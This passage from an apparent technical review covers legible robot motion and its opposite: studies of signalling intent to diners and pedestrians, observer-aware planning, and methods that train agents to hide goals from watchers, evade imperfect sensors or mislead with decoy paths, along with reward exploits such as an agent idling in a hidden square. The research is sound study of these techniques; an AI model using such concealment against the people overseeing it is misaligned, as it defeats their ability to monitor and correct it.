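Visibility is a weight that depends on the robot's angle from the direction the customer is looking. It is 1 straight ahead and falls to 0 at the edge of a 120-degree field of view. A path's score is the product of visibility and the probability of the true goal, averaged over time. Visibility replaces the usual extra weight on early moments, because an early signal doesn't help a customer who cannot yet see the robot.

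The researchers showed 300 people videos filmed from five seats around one table in a simulated restaurant. Viewers moved a slider to show whether they thought the robot was coming to their table or to another one. For each table, the robot followed six paths, one fitted to each seat and one planned for an observer who could see everything. The customer with the worst view saw the robot for 43 per cent of the path to their table when it was fitted to their seat, and for 25 per cent when it was planned for the observer who could see everything.

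The main measure was how much of the final part of the path a viewer's guess stayed correct. Fitted paths increased this for viewers in the two seats with the worst views, and for those in the middle seat when the robot was coming to that table. Viewers in the two seats with the best views did not benefit.

A path fitted to one customer often worked less well for the others, although this was statistically clear only when the robot was going to the other table. The distance between two customers did not predict how well a path fitted to one would work for the other. Of two neighbours equally far from the intended customer, the one with the better view of the robot's approach consistently did better. Planning for a whole table therefore requires knowing what each person can see and choosing whose view counts most. Adding up everyone's scores can neglect the people who see least, but favouring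 them can make the path worse for the rest. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* also deals with overlapping fields of view, but includes observers who are meant to stay unsure of the robot's goal (see "Friendly and hostile observers watching at once").

Some of the fitted paths were also more confusing. When the robot was coming to their table, viewers in one seat became unsure again after making a guess an average of 0.81 times per video, up from 0.38. Taylor and colleagues suspect that sharp turns made the robot look as if it was about to pass by. Their formula infers the goal from distances, but 158 participants said they had judged by the direction of movement, and only 63 mentioned the distance to the tables. Many also wanted the robot to look at the table it was going to. The videos had a fixed view, so the study doesn't show how much it would help if customers could turn their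 heads.

### Showing a destination or a passing side

A pedestrian who meets a robot in a corridor has to get out of its way, whereas diners can stay seated while they work out where it is going. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis argue that the pedestrian doesn't much need to know the robot's destination and mainly needs to know which side it will pass on. They tested this in two experiments in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*.

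Their model of the pedestrian's beliefs uses the goal-inference formula with 1/λ in place of β, which sets how strong a preference for efficient moves the observer expects. They use λ to represent inattention, so the pedestrian learns less from the robot's path when λ is higher. On the grid, after one step left, raising λ from 1 to 4 lowers the probability that the goal is the left corner from 0.88 to 0.62. A high λ could equally describe an attentive observer who expects the robot to move inefficiently. The experiments tested the effect of distraction, but they did not compare values of λ and so did not test this model of it.

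In the first experiment, 45 people walked back and forth along an artificial corridor 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, putting stickers on a pad at each end. A wheeled robot travelled in the opposite direction at 0.33 metres per second, so the robot and the participant met head-on each time. Each participant completed one round with each of five controllers, and the researchers balanced the order.

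The destination controller treated the two ends of the corridor as the robot's possible goals. The most efficient path to one end is also the clearest sign that the robot is going there, so the robot drove straight. The fixed-side controller added artificial goals to the left and right of the corridor's end, and steered towards one of them chosen at random. The adaptive-side controller used the same artificial goals, but predicted which side the person would take and signalled the other. Social Momentum, an existing method, calculates how the person and the robot are moving around each other and exaggerates the robot's movement towards whichever passing side is already emerging. The fifth controller avoided collisions without trying to signal anything.

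| What the robot showed | Passing settled, seconds before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoiding | Competence rating (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | 0.08 | 9% | 4.62 |
| Nothing | 0.28 | 14% | 5.05 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 | 18% | 5.05 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 | 19% | 5.66 |
| Social Momentum | 1.63 | 23% | 5.75 |

To calculate the times, the researchers worked out how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They counted an encounter as settled once this predicted distance reached 0.8 metres and stayed there.

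The robot that showed its destination did no better than the one that showed nothing, and the small difference in times was not statistically significant. People in a corridor could already see where the robot was going, and the straight path that showed its destination also kept it in their way. Participants said this robot ignored where they were and seemed about to bump into them. They also changed speed more abruptly than with any of the controllers that signalled a side.

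These times need some caution because the researchers chose the measure after collecting the data. The measure also partly reflects the robot's own movement, since a robot that moves aside early increases the predicted distance whether or not the person has understood it. Even so, people did more than three quarters of the avoiding under every controller. They also walked more smoothly with the controllers that signalled a side, which the researchers had planned to measure from the start.

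A shared habit of passing on one side does not explain why encounters with the fixed-side controller settled earlier, because that controller followed the custom only about half the time. Across all encounters, 69 per cent ended with the person and the robot passing on the customary side. The figure was higher for the destination controller (81 per cent) and the controller that signalled nothing (76 per cent), because both left the choice to the person.

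The fixed and adaptive controllers settled encounters equally early, but participants rated the adaptive one as more competent. Some complained that the fixed-side robot did not adapt to how they walked. This suggests that people liked it when a robot gave way to them, as well as when it made its side clear.

The questionnaire also asked participants whether they could tell quickly and accurately where the robot wanted to go. Their answers did not differ significantly between controllers, even though their walking did. This may be because "where" could mean the end of the corridor, which was obvious in every round. The researchers did not ask which side the robot would pass on. A question written for a robot reaching for a cup may therefore not measure what matters in a corridor.

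### Walking with divided attention

In the second experiment, another 45 people listened to a spoken passage and answered questions about it on a phone while they walked. They were tested with only the adaptive-side controller, Social Momentum and the controller without a signal. They found the task more mentally demanding than the first group had and walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second compared with 1.11.

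Signalling a side still helped. The passing side was settled 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive-side controller and 0.81 seconds without a signal. People also changed speed significantly less with Social Momentum than without a signal. The average change in speed was also lower with the adaptive-side controller, but that difference was not significant.

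Distracted participants tended to give robots with different controllers similar scores for competence and discomfort, even though the participants moved differently around them. Goyal and colleagues suggest that people with divided attention may respond to movement in the corner of their eye without consciously working out what the robot intends. If so, a designer who relied only on questionnaires could wrongly conclude that the signal had no effect.

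The researchers expected legible motion to help distracted people even more than attentive ones, but found no evidence of this. They also cannot show that it helps both equally, because they compared separate groups and took the attentive group's data from the first experiment. The distraction may have been mild, since 91 per cent of participants answered the comprehension questions perfectly, and the robot moved so slowly that people could safely think about something else. The participants came mostly from one university community and averaged 22 years old in the first study and 24 in the second. All met a single robot in one artificial corridor, so the results may not apply to crowds, faster robots or older people.

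### When people want to know the destination

Knowing a robot's destination can matter more when people can still choose their own route. *But Where Are You Going?!* (Fraune and Knepper) describes five small studies of people who work around Amazon's warehouse robots. Workers wanted to know each robot's destination, including which aisle it would enter, so they could plan their own routes. One suggested putting a sign on the back of the robot showing the number of its drop-off point.

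The layout of a warehouse helps explain this. One of the researchers worked a shift moving carts and found that they were nearly as wide as most of the walkways, which made passing difficult. Workers chose quieter routes and sometimes turned back to avoid meeting someone. A worker who knows a robot's destination early enough can avoid meeting it, but once they are face to face, it becomes more important to know which side to pass on. Workers recommended that robots keep to one side of the aisle, which would show from a distance where there was room to pass.

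Participants also preferred explicit signals to exaggerated movement. In one of the studies, 20 workers and managers acted out encounters, some playing the robot. When two met head-on, those playing robots tended to wave or imitate a car's indicators to show which way they would go, and none exaggerated their path. Fraune and Knepper point out that nobody had tried these suggestions in practice, and that people may not like a feature once they have used it.

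### Lights, gaze and words

Indicators are harder to understand on a robot than on a car. *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability* (Fernandez, John and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot with flashing lights on one side that met people in a corridor. In a pilot study, some people thought the lights showed where the robot was going, while others took them as instructions for where they should go.

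In the main experiment, the robot always moved to the side that people usually take, and moved too late for them to react to the movement itself. The person and the robot got in each other's way in all ten encounters without lights and in nine of ten with them. When the robot had first changed lanes with its lights flashing at the far end of the corridor, this happened in only two of ten encounters. One demonstration taught most people what the signal meant, but passers-by in a public place may not have seen one.

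People need less teaching to understand gaze. In *Using Human-Inspired Signals to Disambiguate Navigational Intentions*, Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) first had two members of their team walk towards people in a university hallway. When the walkers looked in the direction they were about to go, 25 per cent of encounters led to a near-collision or an awkward shuffle. When they looked the opposite way, 48 per cent did. The researchers then gave a robot an animated head on a screen, which turned towards the side it would take. When the robot used lights instead, people got in its way in all 11 encounters. With the head, they did so in 8 of 16, because they misread it or did not react in time. Hart and colleagues think this may be partly because it is hard to tell where a face on a flat screen is looking.

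Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared more kinds of signal on one four-legged robot. They asked 210 people to watch short videos and choose the robot's next action from six answers. The robot followed the same path in each scene and signalled its next action by leaning or gesturing, or with lights, text or speech.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
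| None | about 14% |
| Body movement | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Written text | about 88% |

Body movement made people more accurate but slightly less confident than they were with no signal. It is unsurprising that words worked well, since a display reading "TURNING LEFT" almost gives the answer. The researchers also enlarged the display in the videos, so it was easier to read than it would be across a busy room. They had not optimised the body movements for legibility, and the robot did not exaggerate its path, so the study does not show how motion planned to be legible would compare with words.

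Results from videos may also be too optimistic. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, ran nearly the same test online, with usable responses from 97 people, and in a museum, with 139 visitors. The robot either used a strip of lights or carried a small humanoid robot that spoke, pointed and turned its head. People interpreted 65 per cent of the messages correctly online but only 35 per cent in person. Accuracy fell most for the lights, possibly because of noise, distractions and poor viewing angles.

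The best channel also depended on the message. Across both settings, 77 per cent of answers correctly identified an upcoming turn when the humanoid announced it, compared with 33 per cent when lights signalled it. But when an obstacle blocked the robot, flashing red lights led 77 per cent to recognise a problem, compared with 54 per cent when the humanoid spoke and pointed and 28 per cent when it only pointed. Red commonly means that something is wrong, whereas a moving yellow light has no settled meaning on a robot indoors. Schreiter and colleagues recommend lights for simple states such as errors, and speech combined with gesture for directions.

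### When signals disagree

In the videos of the four-legged robot, combining signals that agreed made people more confident but no more accurate than explicit signals alone. When the signals conflicted, for example when the text announced a right turn while the body turned left, confidence fell. It fell further when body movement contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals contradicted each other. Even then, people were no less confident than when the robot gave no signal, and any loss of trust was not statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues had expected conflicts to do more damage. Designers therefore cannot rely on contradictory signals to make people cautious.

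Conflicts can also arise between machines that each signal correctly. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied displays on the outside of automated cars. They had 45 people cross a four-lane street in virtual reality while watching cars in different lanes. Some displays described what the car was doing, such as "Braking", and others told the pedestrian what to do, such as "Walk".

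Both kinds of signal, "Braking" and "Walk", increased mental effort and could distract people from the traffic around them. Signals were most misleading when they came from a car giving way in one lane while the pedestrian had to deal with oncoming traffic in another. "Braking" took up more of people's attention, but "Walk" led to more misjudgements in this situation. The instruction makes sense for the lane where the car has stopped, but a pedestrian can easily take it to mean the whole road is clear. The participants were aged 20 to 28, and 78 per cent worked or did research in transport, so Ye and colleagues may have underestimated how often other pedestrians would make this mistake.

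## Policies trained to share or hide a goal

An agent's choice of actions can reveal its goal, as can the way it moves. An observer can learn from the order in which a robot fetches parts or stacks blocks, so a planner can choose that order based on what it will reveal. Persiani and Hellström use existing planning software to produce several different plans that all reach the goal. They then calculate what an observer would infer after each step and keep the plan that makes the goal clearest on average. In their tests, clearer plans were generally less efficient, and some kinds of task offered more scope for clarity than others.

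A fixed plan is enough when every action has its intended effect. If a block can slip or a wheel can skid, the agent needs a policy that gives an action for every state it might end up in. Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state and the reward for each step. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

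### Rewards that depend on the observer's belief

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward depends on the state and the action. *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) lets the reward also depend on an observer's belief. This observer-aware version adds a list of "types", usually the possible goals, and a belief function that gives each type a probability based on everything the agent has done so far. The designer decides which beliefs earn the agent a reward.

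For legibility, the penalty at each step can be the distance between the observer's belief and complete certainty about the true goal. After one step left on the five-by-five grid, the observer assigns the two corners probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, which is a straight-line distance of 0.17 from certainty (1 and 0). Over six steps, the penalties total 0.30 on the left-first path and 3.02 on the up-first path, so a planner that minimises the total penalty goes left first.

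In one of Miura and Zilberstein's examples, which doesn't involve paths, a robot has to spell ARMS with lettered blocks, and the observer thinks it might be spelling RAMS. The efficient first move is to take the S off its pile, but that fits both words. Under the legible policy, the robot first puts the R on top of the A, so RAMS would then take more work to finish than ARMS.

The same method can produce different behaviour if the designer changes the reward. Adding a randomly acting agent to the types the observer considers, and penalising the observer's belief in that type, makes the agent more explicable. In a maze, this shortened the detour the agent took to show its goal. Types can also represent abilities. If the observer doubts that a robot can lift an oddly shaped block, the robot can pick the block up and put it down again. Without a penalty for odd behaviour, it may keep doing so.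 To hide a goal, the designer can reward the observer's uncertainty, but must also reward the task, because an agent rewarded only for uncertainty can stand still.

The belief function can describe any observer, including an informed one. Miura and Zilberstein's examples use the naive observer assumed in inverse planning. They warn that this is risky for deception, because an observer who suspects manipulation will interpret the same moves differently.

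### How hard the planning is

Most methods for solving Markov decision processes assume that a state's value doesn't depend on how the agent reached it. That assumption fails here because the observer's belief depends on the whole history. Miura and Zilberstein proved that planning a fixed number of steps ahead for a Bayesian observer is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. No known method solves all such problems quickly. The planning problem is still NP-hard even if actions never fail and the agent may use only policies that ignore history.

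The problem is still easier than the most general version, in which the agent and the observer both act and each models the other, because it assumes that the observer only watches, the agent knows how the observer reasons, and both see everything relevant. The first assumption does not quite fit one of the examples, in which a self-driving car brakes early to show a pedestrian that it will stop. The model has the pedestrian walking on whatever the car does, which Miura and Zilberstein admit is not strictly true. It also leaves out the pedestrian's response, which is much of the reason for signalling.

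In their experiments, an exact search exceeded its limits of one hour or 2 gigabytes of memory on some problems. An approximate search that simulates many possible futures scored better than the ordinary efficient policy on every problem except one, where the efficient policy was already optimal. Later, *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) introduced approximate methods with guarantees, and *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) let the agent combine informative actions with explicit messages.

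### Observers who see part of the task

Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, dropped the assumption that the observer sees everything. Their observer receives only some observations and uses them to infer where the agent probably is and what its goal is. The agent knows what the observer has seen. What the observer infers can also change over time, so the framework covers agents that switch goals and predictability problems, where the observer guesses each next action. Dropping the assumption leaves planning in the same complexity class.

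One test used a maze with three possible goals, in which the observer could see the agent in only one row of squares. When the goal was on the left, the agent went to the leftmost visible square and returned to it several times before continuing to the goal. Each appearance there made the observer more confident that the agent's goal was the left one. The agent did not do this when the remaining route to the goal was short. In a second maze, the observer had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing the agent in a visible square, and the agent chose a longer route with more visible squares.

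With the goal on the left, the combined penalty for travel and unclear intentions fell from 4.12 for the most efficient policy to 3.59, while the travel penalty alone rose from 0.13 to 0.15. With the goal in the middle, the combined penalty fell from 3.56 to 3.10 and the travel penalty rose from 0.11 to 0.18. These figures come from the model's own observer, which is limited to the three goals. A person who saw a robot keep returning to the same spot might think it had broken down, but the study didn't test this with human observers.

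A reward based on an observer's beliefs can go wrong. Lepers and colleagues rewarded an agent for making its next action predictable, with no penalty for taking time. The agent ended up in a hidden square, repeating the action "down" for ever. The observer inferred that the agent was somewhere else, where "down" was also the likely move, so its predictions stayed correct. When a small penalty was added for each move, the agent went to its goal.

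### A leader that shows its partner what comes next

These planners score beliefs, but a clearer belief is useful only if it helps someone do better. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, measured this benefit in simulated teams of two. The leader knew the order in which the team had to deal with its targets, and the follower used Bayes' rule to infer the current target from the leader's actions.

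The researchers first trained both agents on the task reward alone. They then kept the follower's policy fixed and trained a legible leader, whose reward was the probability of its true target given its current state and action. In tests, half the teams had this leader and half had a leader trained only on the task. The researchers call the task-trained leader "optimal", but its reward did not account for a partner who has to guess its target, so a less direct leader could still make the team faster.

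In the foraging task, six food items lay on a grid, and both agents had to come to an item to pick it up. Faria and colleagues ran 250 simulations for each of the two types of leader on each of seven grid sizes, with the same starting positions and target orders for both. In the pursuit task, two hunters had to catch seven prey that moved as far away as they could. The researchers ran 200 simulations of this task for each type of leader on each grid size.

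| Task | Grid | Follower identified targets sooner with legible leader | Team finished sooner with legible leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 5×5 | No clear difference (p = 0.08) | No (38 steps against 39) |
| Foraging | 6×6 and 7×7 | Yes | Yes |
| Foraging | 8×8 | Yes | No (54 steps against 55) |
| Foraging | 10×10, 15×15 and 20×20 | Yes, by about 8 to 17 steps per item | Yes |
| Pursuit | 10×10 | Yes | Yes (90 steps against 113) |
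| Pursuit | 15×15 | Yes | No (about 135 each) |
| Pursuit | 20×20 | No (about 41 steps each) | No (about 315 each) |

In foraging, legible leaders helped followers most on the larger grids, where food items lay farther apart and a leader had more room to take a distinctive route. On grids of 8×8 and smaller, they saved the follower only half a step to one step per item. In pursuit, legible leaders helped most on the smaller grids. On the middle-sized grid, followers recognised the target sooner, but the team caught the prey no faster. Similarly, the people making tea with a robot guessed the cup earlier but did not reliably finish earlier.

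Faria and colleagues suggest that on a large grid, a leader that moves directly gives the prey less time to cluster, which cancels out the benefit of clear signals. They propose a leader that signals while the prey are spread out, then moves directly once clusters begin to form, but they did not test this. The prey in their study fled without inferring whom the hunters were targeting, so the study does not measure what happens when an opponent can also read the signals.

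### Training without a model of the observer

The methods so far need a model of how the observer infers goals. So does earlier work on teaching by demonstration, in which a person showing a task chooses actions for what the learner will infer, not just to complete the task. On the grid, all 15 shortest routes to the left corner work equally well, but someone demonstrating "go to the left corner" would do best to start by going left. If the teacher misjudges what the learner will infer, the demonstration can teach the wrong thing.

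Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, train an agent without any such model and without contact with the observer. They have in mind cases where practising with others would be expensive or dangerous, such as training costly robots. The agent needs to know only whether the observer will be a friend or a rival. During training it maximises

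expected reward + β × I(action; goal | state)

The last term is the mutual information between action and goal, given the state, which Strouse and colleagues call action information. A positive β rewards the agent for actions that depend on its goal and so reveal it, a negative β penalizes those actions, and a β of zero trains the agent only on the task. This β is different from the earlier one, which measured how strictly an observer expects efficiency.

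The information term has a simple form. Let π_g(a | s) be the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g. Averaging these probabilities over all goals, weighted by how often each goal occurs, gives π₀(a | s), the probability of the action to someone who doesn't know the goal. Strouse and colleagues call this average the base policy and compare it to a habit. An action gives away the goal to the extent that it is more probable under π_g than under π₀, and the logarithm of the ratio measures this in bits. Averaging over the actions in one state gives

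divergence(s, g) = Σ_a π_g(a | s) × log₂[π_g(a | s) ÷ π₀(a | s)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The action information is the average of this divergence over goals and the states the agent visits.

Suppose that in the starting square of the grid, the agent goes left with probability 0.75 and up with probability 0.25 when it wants the left corner, and goes right instead of left when it wants the right corner, with the same probabilities. The base policy is then 0.375 left, 0.375 right and 0.25 up. When the agent wants the left corner, it is twice as likely to go left as under the base policy, a log ratio of 1 bit, and equally likely to go up, a log ratio of 0. The divergence is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75 bits. This makes sense because the first move reveals the goal three times in four and otherwise gives the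 observer no information about it.

### One training update

The agent learns by policy gradient, a trial-and-error method. The program draws a goal, lets the agent act until the episode ends, and then adjusts the policy at each step the agent took. Suppose the goal is the left corner, β is −0.025, and the agent happens to go up four times and then left twice.

The program first adds β times the divergence to the reward at each step. If the divergence is 0.75 bits in every square on the way, each step carries a penalty of about 0.019. It then adds up the adjusted rewards from the current step onwards. With a discount factor of 0.8, the reward of 1 for reaching the corner on the sixth move is worth 0.33 at the start, and the penalties take off 0.07, leaving 0.26. Next, it compares this with the return it had expected from that square with that goal. If it had expected 0.20, the episode went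 0.06 better. The update to the policy is

0.06 × ∇ log π_g(up | start) + β × ∇ divergence(start, g)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change in the policy's settings that raises a quantity fastest. Since the return was better than expected, the first part makes "up" more likely the next time the agent is in this square with this goal. Because returns include later steps, this part also steers the agent towards squares where it can keep hiding its goal. The second part acts only on the current square. With a negative β, it moves probability from "left", which reveals the goal, to "up", which does not. Finally, the program moves its expected return from 0.20 towards 0.26.

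Such a small β works because many routes are equally short. Two extra moves would cut the discounted reward from 0.33 to 0.21, and even a full bit of information at every step would add only about 0.10. A detour from this square is therefore never worth taking, so the information term only affects which of the shortest routes the agent takes.

### Information in actions and in positions

Action information assumes that the observer can see what the agent does in each state. Often the observer can't, for instance when the actions are forces in a robot's joints. Strouse and colleagues therefore also tried state information, the mutual information between the goal and the agent's position. It compares how often the agent visits a state under one goal with how often it visits that state overall. If the agent visits a square twice as often with the left goal as it does on average, a visit there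 with that goal counts as 1 bit.

State information is harder to optimise. The program must count visits to every state for every goal, which is feasible on a grid but would need an approximation with continuous positions. The update must also make states typical of the current goal rarer under the other goals. In Strouse and colleagues' grid, the two measures led to similar policies because each action determined the next position.

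Both measures are averages over single moments. A sharing agent can therefore earn a full bit at every step by always taking an action it would not take in that state with the other goal, even though an observer has only one bit to learn in the whole episode. State information also ignores order. If an agent visited the same squares equally often with either goal but in the opposite order, its state information would be zero, even though an observer who followed the sequence could tell the goals apart.

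### What hiding does to a rival

The first experiment used the same layout as the worked example, a five-by-five grid with goals in the top corners. The correct corner for that episode gave a reward of 1 and the other gave −1, and the agent began each episode in a random square. With β at 0.025, it learned to go left from most squares when the goal was on the left and right when it was on the right. With β at −0.025, it learned to go up as far as it could before turning. These are the left-first and up-first paths, but here training produced them without a model of anyone's inferences. With β at zero, the agent learned an arbitrary mixture of the two.

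Strouse and colleagues then froze the agent's policy and trained an observer, a neural network with a memory of the agent's moves, to reach the same goal without being told which it was. They trained five agents for each value of β and ten observers for each agent, and reported the best observer for each agent. The observers took about 30 per cent longer to reach the goal when the agent hid it than when the agent shared it, and the hiding agent reached the goal first more often, by a similar margin. Results for agents trained without the information term fell in between, closer to those for the sharing agents.

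The best of ten is a demanding test of how well an agent hides its goal. These observers had also practised against the same agent they faced, and they still lost time. The 30 per cent is a rough estimate because each setting had only five agents.

The agent could hide its goal in that grid without any disadvantage, but in the second experiment hiding required a longer trip. The agent needed a key to open the door to its goal, and it could carry only one. It could take a nearby key that fitted only one door, or a master key farther away that fitted both. The observer started closer to the doors and had keys of its own, so if the agent picked up a single-door key, the observer learned the goal and could get there first.

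This time β was 0.25 or −0.25, ten times as strong as before. Agents with a β of zero or 0.25 always took the short route, and the observer beat or tied with them in about 100 per cent of episodes. With a β of −0.25, agents learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and the observer beat or tied with these agents much less than half the time. They had given up reward in training, where they never met the observer, but this helped them in the race.

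In the other half of the runs, the agent did not learn the longer route, so the method does not reliably find a disguise that requires a detour. The designer also has to choose β in advance. Strouse and colleagues show that optimising information is the same as optimising the outcome when the observer makes a single guess between two goals. With more goals, or when timing matters, optimising one may not optimise the other, and a β that suits one contest may suit another badly.

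### What zero information guarantees

If the agent acts the same way whatever its goal, each action is equally likely under every goal, so Bayes' rule leaves the observer's probabilities for the goals unchanged. Even an observer who knows the agent's full policy therefore learns nothing about the goal from its actions when action information is zero.

In a weaker disguise, the agent goes up first when its goal is the left corner, but straight to the right when its goal is the right corner. This fools only a naive observer. The first move carries a full bit of action information, because the agent never makes the same first move for both goals. A negative β therefore trains the agent not to use this disguise, even though it would work on a naive observer.

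An agent that must reach its goal cannot keep the information at zero to the end. On the grid, the two policies must diverge in the top row at the latest, and that one move fully reveals the goal. Strouse and colleagues cite Tsitsiklis and Xu (2018), who showed that an agent can make its goal harder to predict only by taking longer to reach it. That result assumes, among other things, that the opponent only has to name the goal. In the grid experiment, the agent could hide its goal without taking longer because many routes were equally short. The key-and-door game is closer to the case that Tsitsiklis and Xu describe.

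### Information that nobody reads

High information guarantees much less than zero information does, because it only sets an upper limit on what an observer could infer. Strouse and colleagues note that an observer with limited computing power may infer less. For example, an observer whose guess is a simple weighted sum of what it sees cannot decode a signal that depends on a combination of moves.

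A positive β also rewards any difference in the agent's actions between goals, whether or not it makes sense to a person. At the first step, moving up for the left corner and right for the right corner is rewarded as much as moving toward the corner in each case. An observer trained with the agent would soon learn that "up" means the left corner, but a passer-by would not know this. The agent's signals in the grid experiment were natural, probably because heading for the true goal was both efficient and distinctive. The experiments had no human observers, so they do not show that agents trained this way are easier for people to read.

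*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses mutual information to measure how much a person's interaction with an assistant reveals about the person's goal. The paper proves that swapping the outcomes of the goals leaves this measure unchanged. In its example with two goals, a working interface gives the person the intended outcome 90 per cent of the time, and a scrambled one never does. Both reveal 0.9 bits about the goal, so an assistant rewarded only for this information would earn the same reward with either interface.

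When an agent signals its own goal, a swapped code is harmless if the observer can learn it, but a naive observer would become confident of the wrong goal while the measured information stayed high. Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score avoids this by counting only the probability the observer assigns to the true goal, but it requires a model of the observer.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also separate two reasons why a goal may stay hidden. Different goals may lead to the same behaviour, or different behaviour may lead to outcomes that an observer cannot tell apart. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, watching an agent can reveal at most one bit about its goal. They measured both effects in 50,000 random one-step tasks with five goals and uncertain outcomes. Of the 2.32 bits needed to identify the goal, the outcome revealed 0.50 bits on average. Randomness in the outcomes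 hid 1.69 bits, and goals that shared the same best action hid 0.14. In tasks like these, an agent that wanted to make its goal clear would gain more from choosing actions with predictable outcomes than from choosing actions that differ more between goals.

Agents can also learn to make their behaviour informative to each other. In *Wanting to be Understood* (2025), each agent earns a reward when its actions help predict what it then sees the other do, and when what it sees helps predict its own next actions. The reward measures mutual influence and does not refer to goals, but it gives each agent a reason to develop signals that the other responds to.

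### Hiding from an observer with imperfect sensors

More recent work on concealment models the observer again, with worst-case assumptions about what they know. Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, train an agent against an observer who knows its exact policy but has only unreliable sensors. The secret is a fact about the agent's route, such as where it started or whether it ended in a sensitive place. The agent maximises the observer's remaining uncertainty about the secret while keeping its task reward above a set minimum. The training algorithm adjusts the balance between the two, so the designer chooses that minimum instead of β.

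In the main test, a robot moved around a grid with five sensor zones, each of which detected it 70 per cent of the time. The trained policy earned a task reward of 0.313, above the required minimum of 0.3, and left the observer with 0.888 bits of uncertainty, out of a possible 1, about whether the robot had ended in a secret square. The robot achieved this by moving between sensor zones or staying out of them. Hiding which of three squares it had started from was harder, because it had to pass some sensors on the way to its goal. In that case the observer was left with 1.01 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 1.58.

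Shi, Udupa and colleagues also show that memory helps an agent hide. In a small example, the agent has two moves and can use each to wait or to leave its starting place. If it leaves, it ends up at random in a secret place or a harmless one and stays there. Each place has a sensor that works half the time. The best plan is to wait for one move and then leave, which gives the sensor only one chance to detect the agent and keeps 0.5 bits of uncertainty. Without memory, the agent cannot tell the first move from the second, so it must leave with the same probability each time and can keep at most about 0.41 bits. Strouse and colleagues trained memoryless policies, so their agents may have missed better ways to hide.

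Hiding a goal is even harder on open ground, because steady progress towards it narrows down the possible goals. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026) treats this as a control problem in which the agent must limit what an observer can infer about its intentions while staying close enough to its intended course. These methods all try to keep the observer uncertain, whereas *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) trains policies that lead the observer to a false belief, as decoy paths do (see "Hiding a goal with ambiguous paths and decoys").

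## Hiding a goal with ambiguous paths and decoys

A planner can hide a goal without any training if it has a model of how the observer draws conclusions. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, describe a convoy taking an important passenger to one of five places. An enemy is watching and will send an assassin once the destination becomes clear, so the convoy needs a route that conceals the destination for as long as possible.

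The convoy can use an ambiguity strategy, which leaves the assassin guessing between several destinations, or a decoy strategy, which sends the assassin to the wrong one.

### The last deceptive point

Masters and Sardina call a point on a route truthful if the observer considers the true goal more probable than any other, and deceptive if not, which includes ties. If all goals start out equally probable, every route begins at a deceptive point. It ends at a truthful one because the observer sees the agent stop. The last deceptive point is the one after which the true goal stays the most probable.

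On the five-by-five grid, the up-first path has its last deceptive point in the middle of the top row, after four moves. The left-first path has its last deceptive point at the start.

Masters and Sardina compare routes by how much of the necessary journey the agent has completed by the last deceptive point. They take the lowest path cost from the start to the goal and subtract the lowest path cost from that point to the goal. This gives 6 − 2 = 4 for the up-first path and 0 for the left-first path. Counting moves would be a poor way to compare routes, since an agent could circle a decoy for hours without getting any closer to its goal. Under their measure, an agent that wandered for fifty moves before reaching the middle of the top row would also score 4.

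They also derived a formula for how close to its goal an agent can get before the goal must show:

radius = (c + a − b) ÷ 2

Here c is the distance between the true goal and another candidate, a is the distance from the start to the true goal, and b is the distance from the start to the other candidate. If there are several other candidates, the radius is the smallest result. On the grid the radius is (4 + 6 − 6) ÷ 2 = 2, so the goal can stay hidden until the agent is two steps from it.

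The formula works because the observer compares how much closer the agent has come to each goal since it started. On the shortest route between the two goals, there is a point where the agent has made equal progress towards both. Anywhere nearer to the true goal than that point, the observer must favour the true goal. If the map has no location exactly at that point, the agent reveals its goal slightly earlier than the formula suggests.

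The radius depends on the starting square. If the agent starts one square farther left, the radius for the left corner falls to (4 + 5 − 7) ÷ 2 = 1, while the radius for the right corner rises to 3. Surprisingly, the nearer goal is easier to hide, because the observer counts only progress since the start, and going straight up still brings the agent closer to both corners by the same amount. An observer who expected agents to choose nearby goals would not be fooled for as long.

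### What a decoy adds, and what it costs

An agent going to the left corner can also pretend to be going to the right one. The table compares three routes, using the naive observer from the worked example.

| Route to the left corner | Moves | Points where the right corner looks likelier | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up four, left two | 6 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Right one, up four, left three | 8 | 5 | 0.17 |
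| Right two, up four, left four | 10 | 7 | 0.09 |

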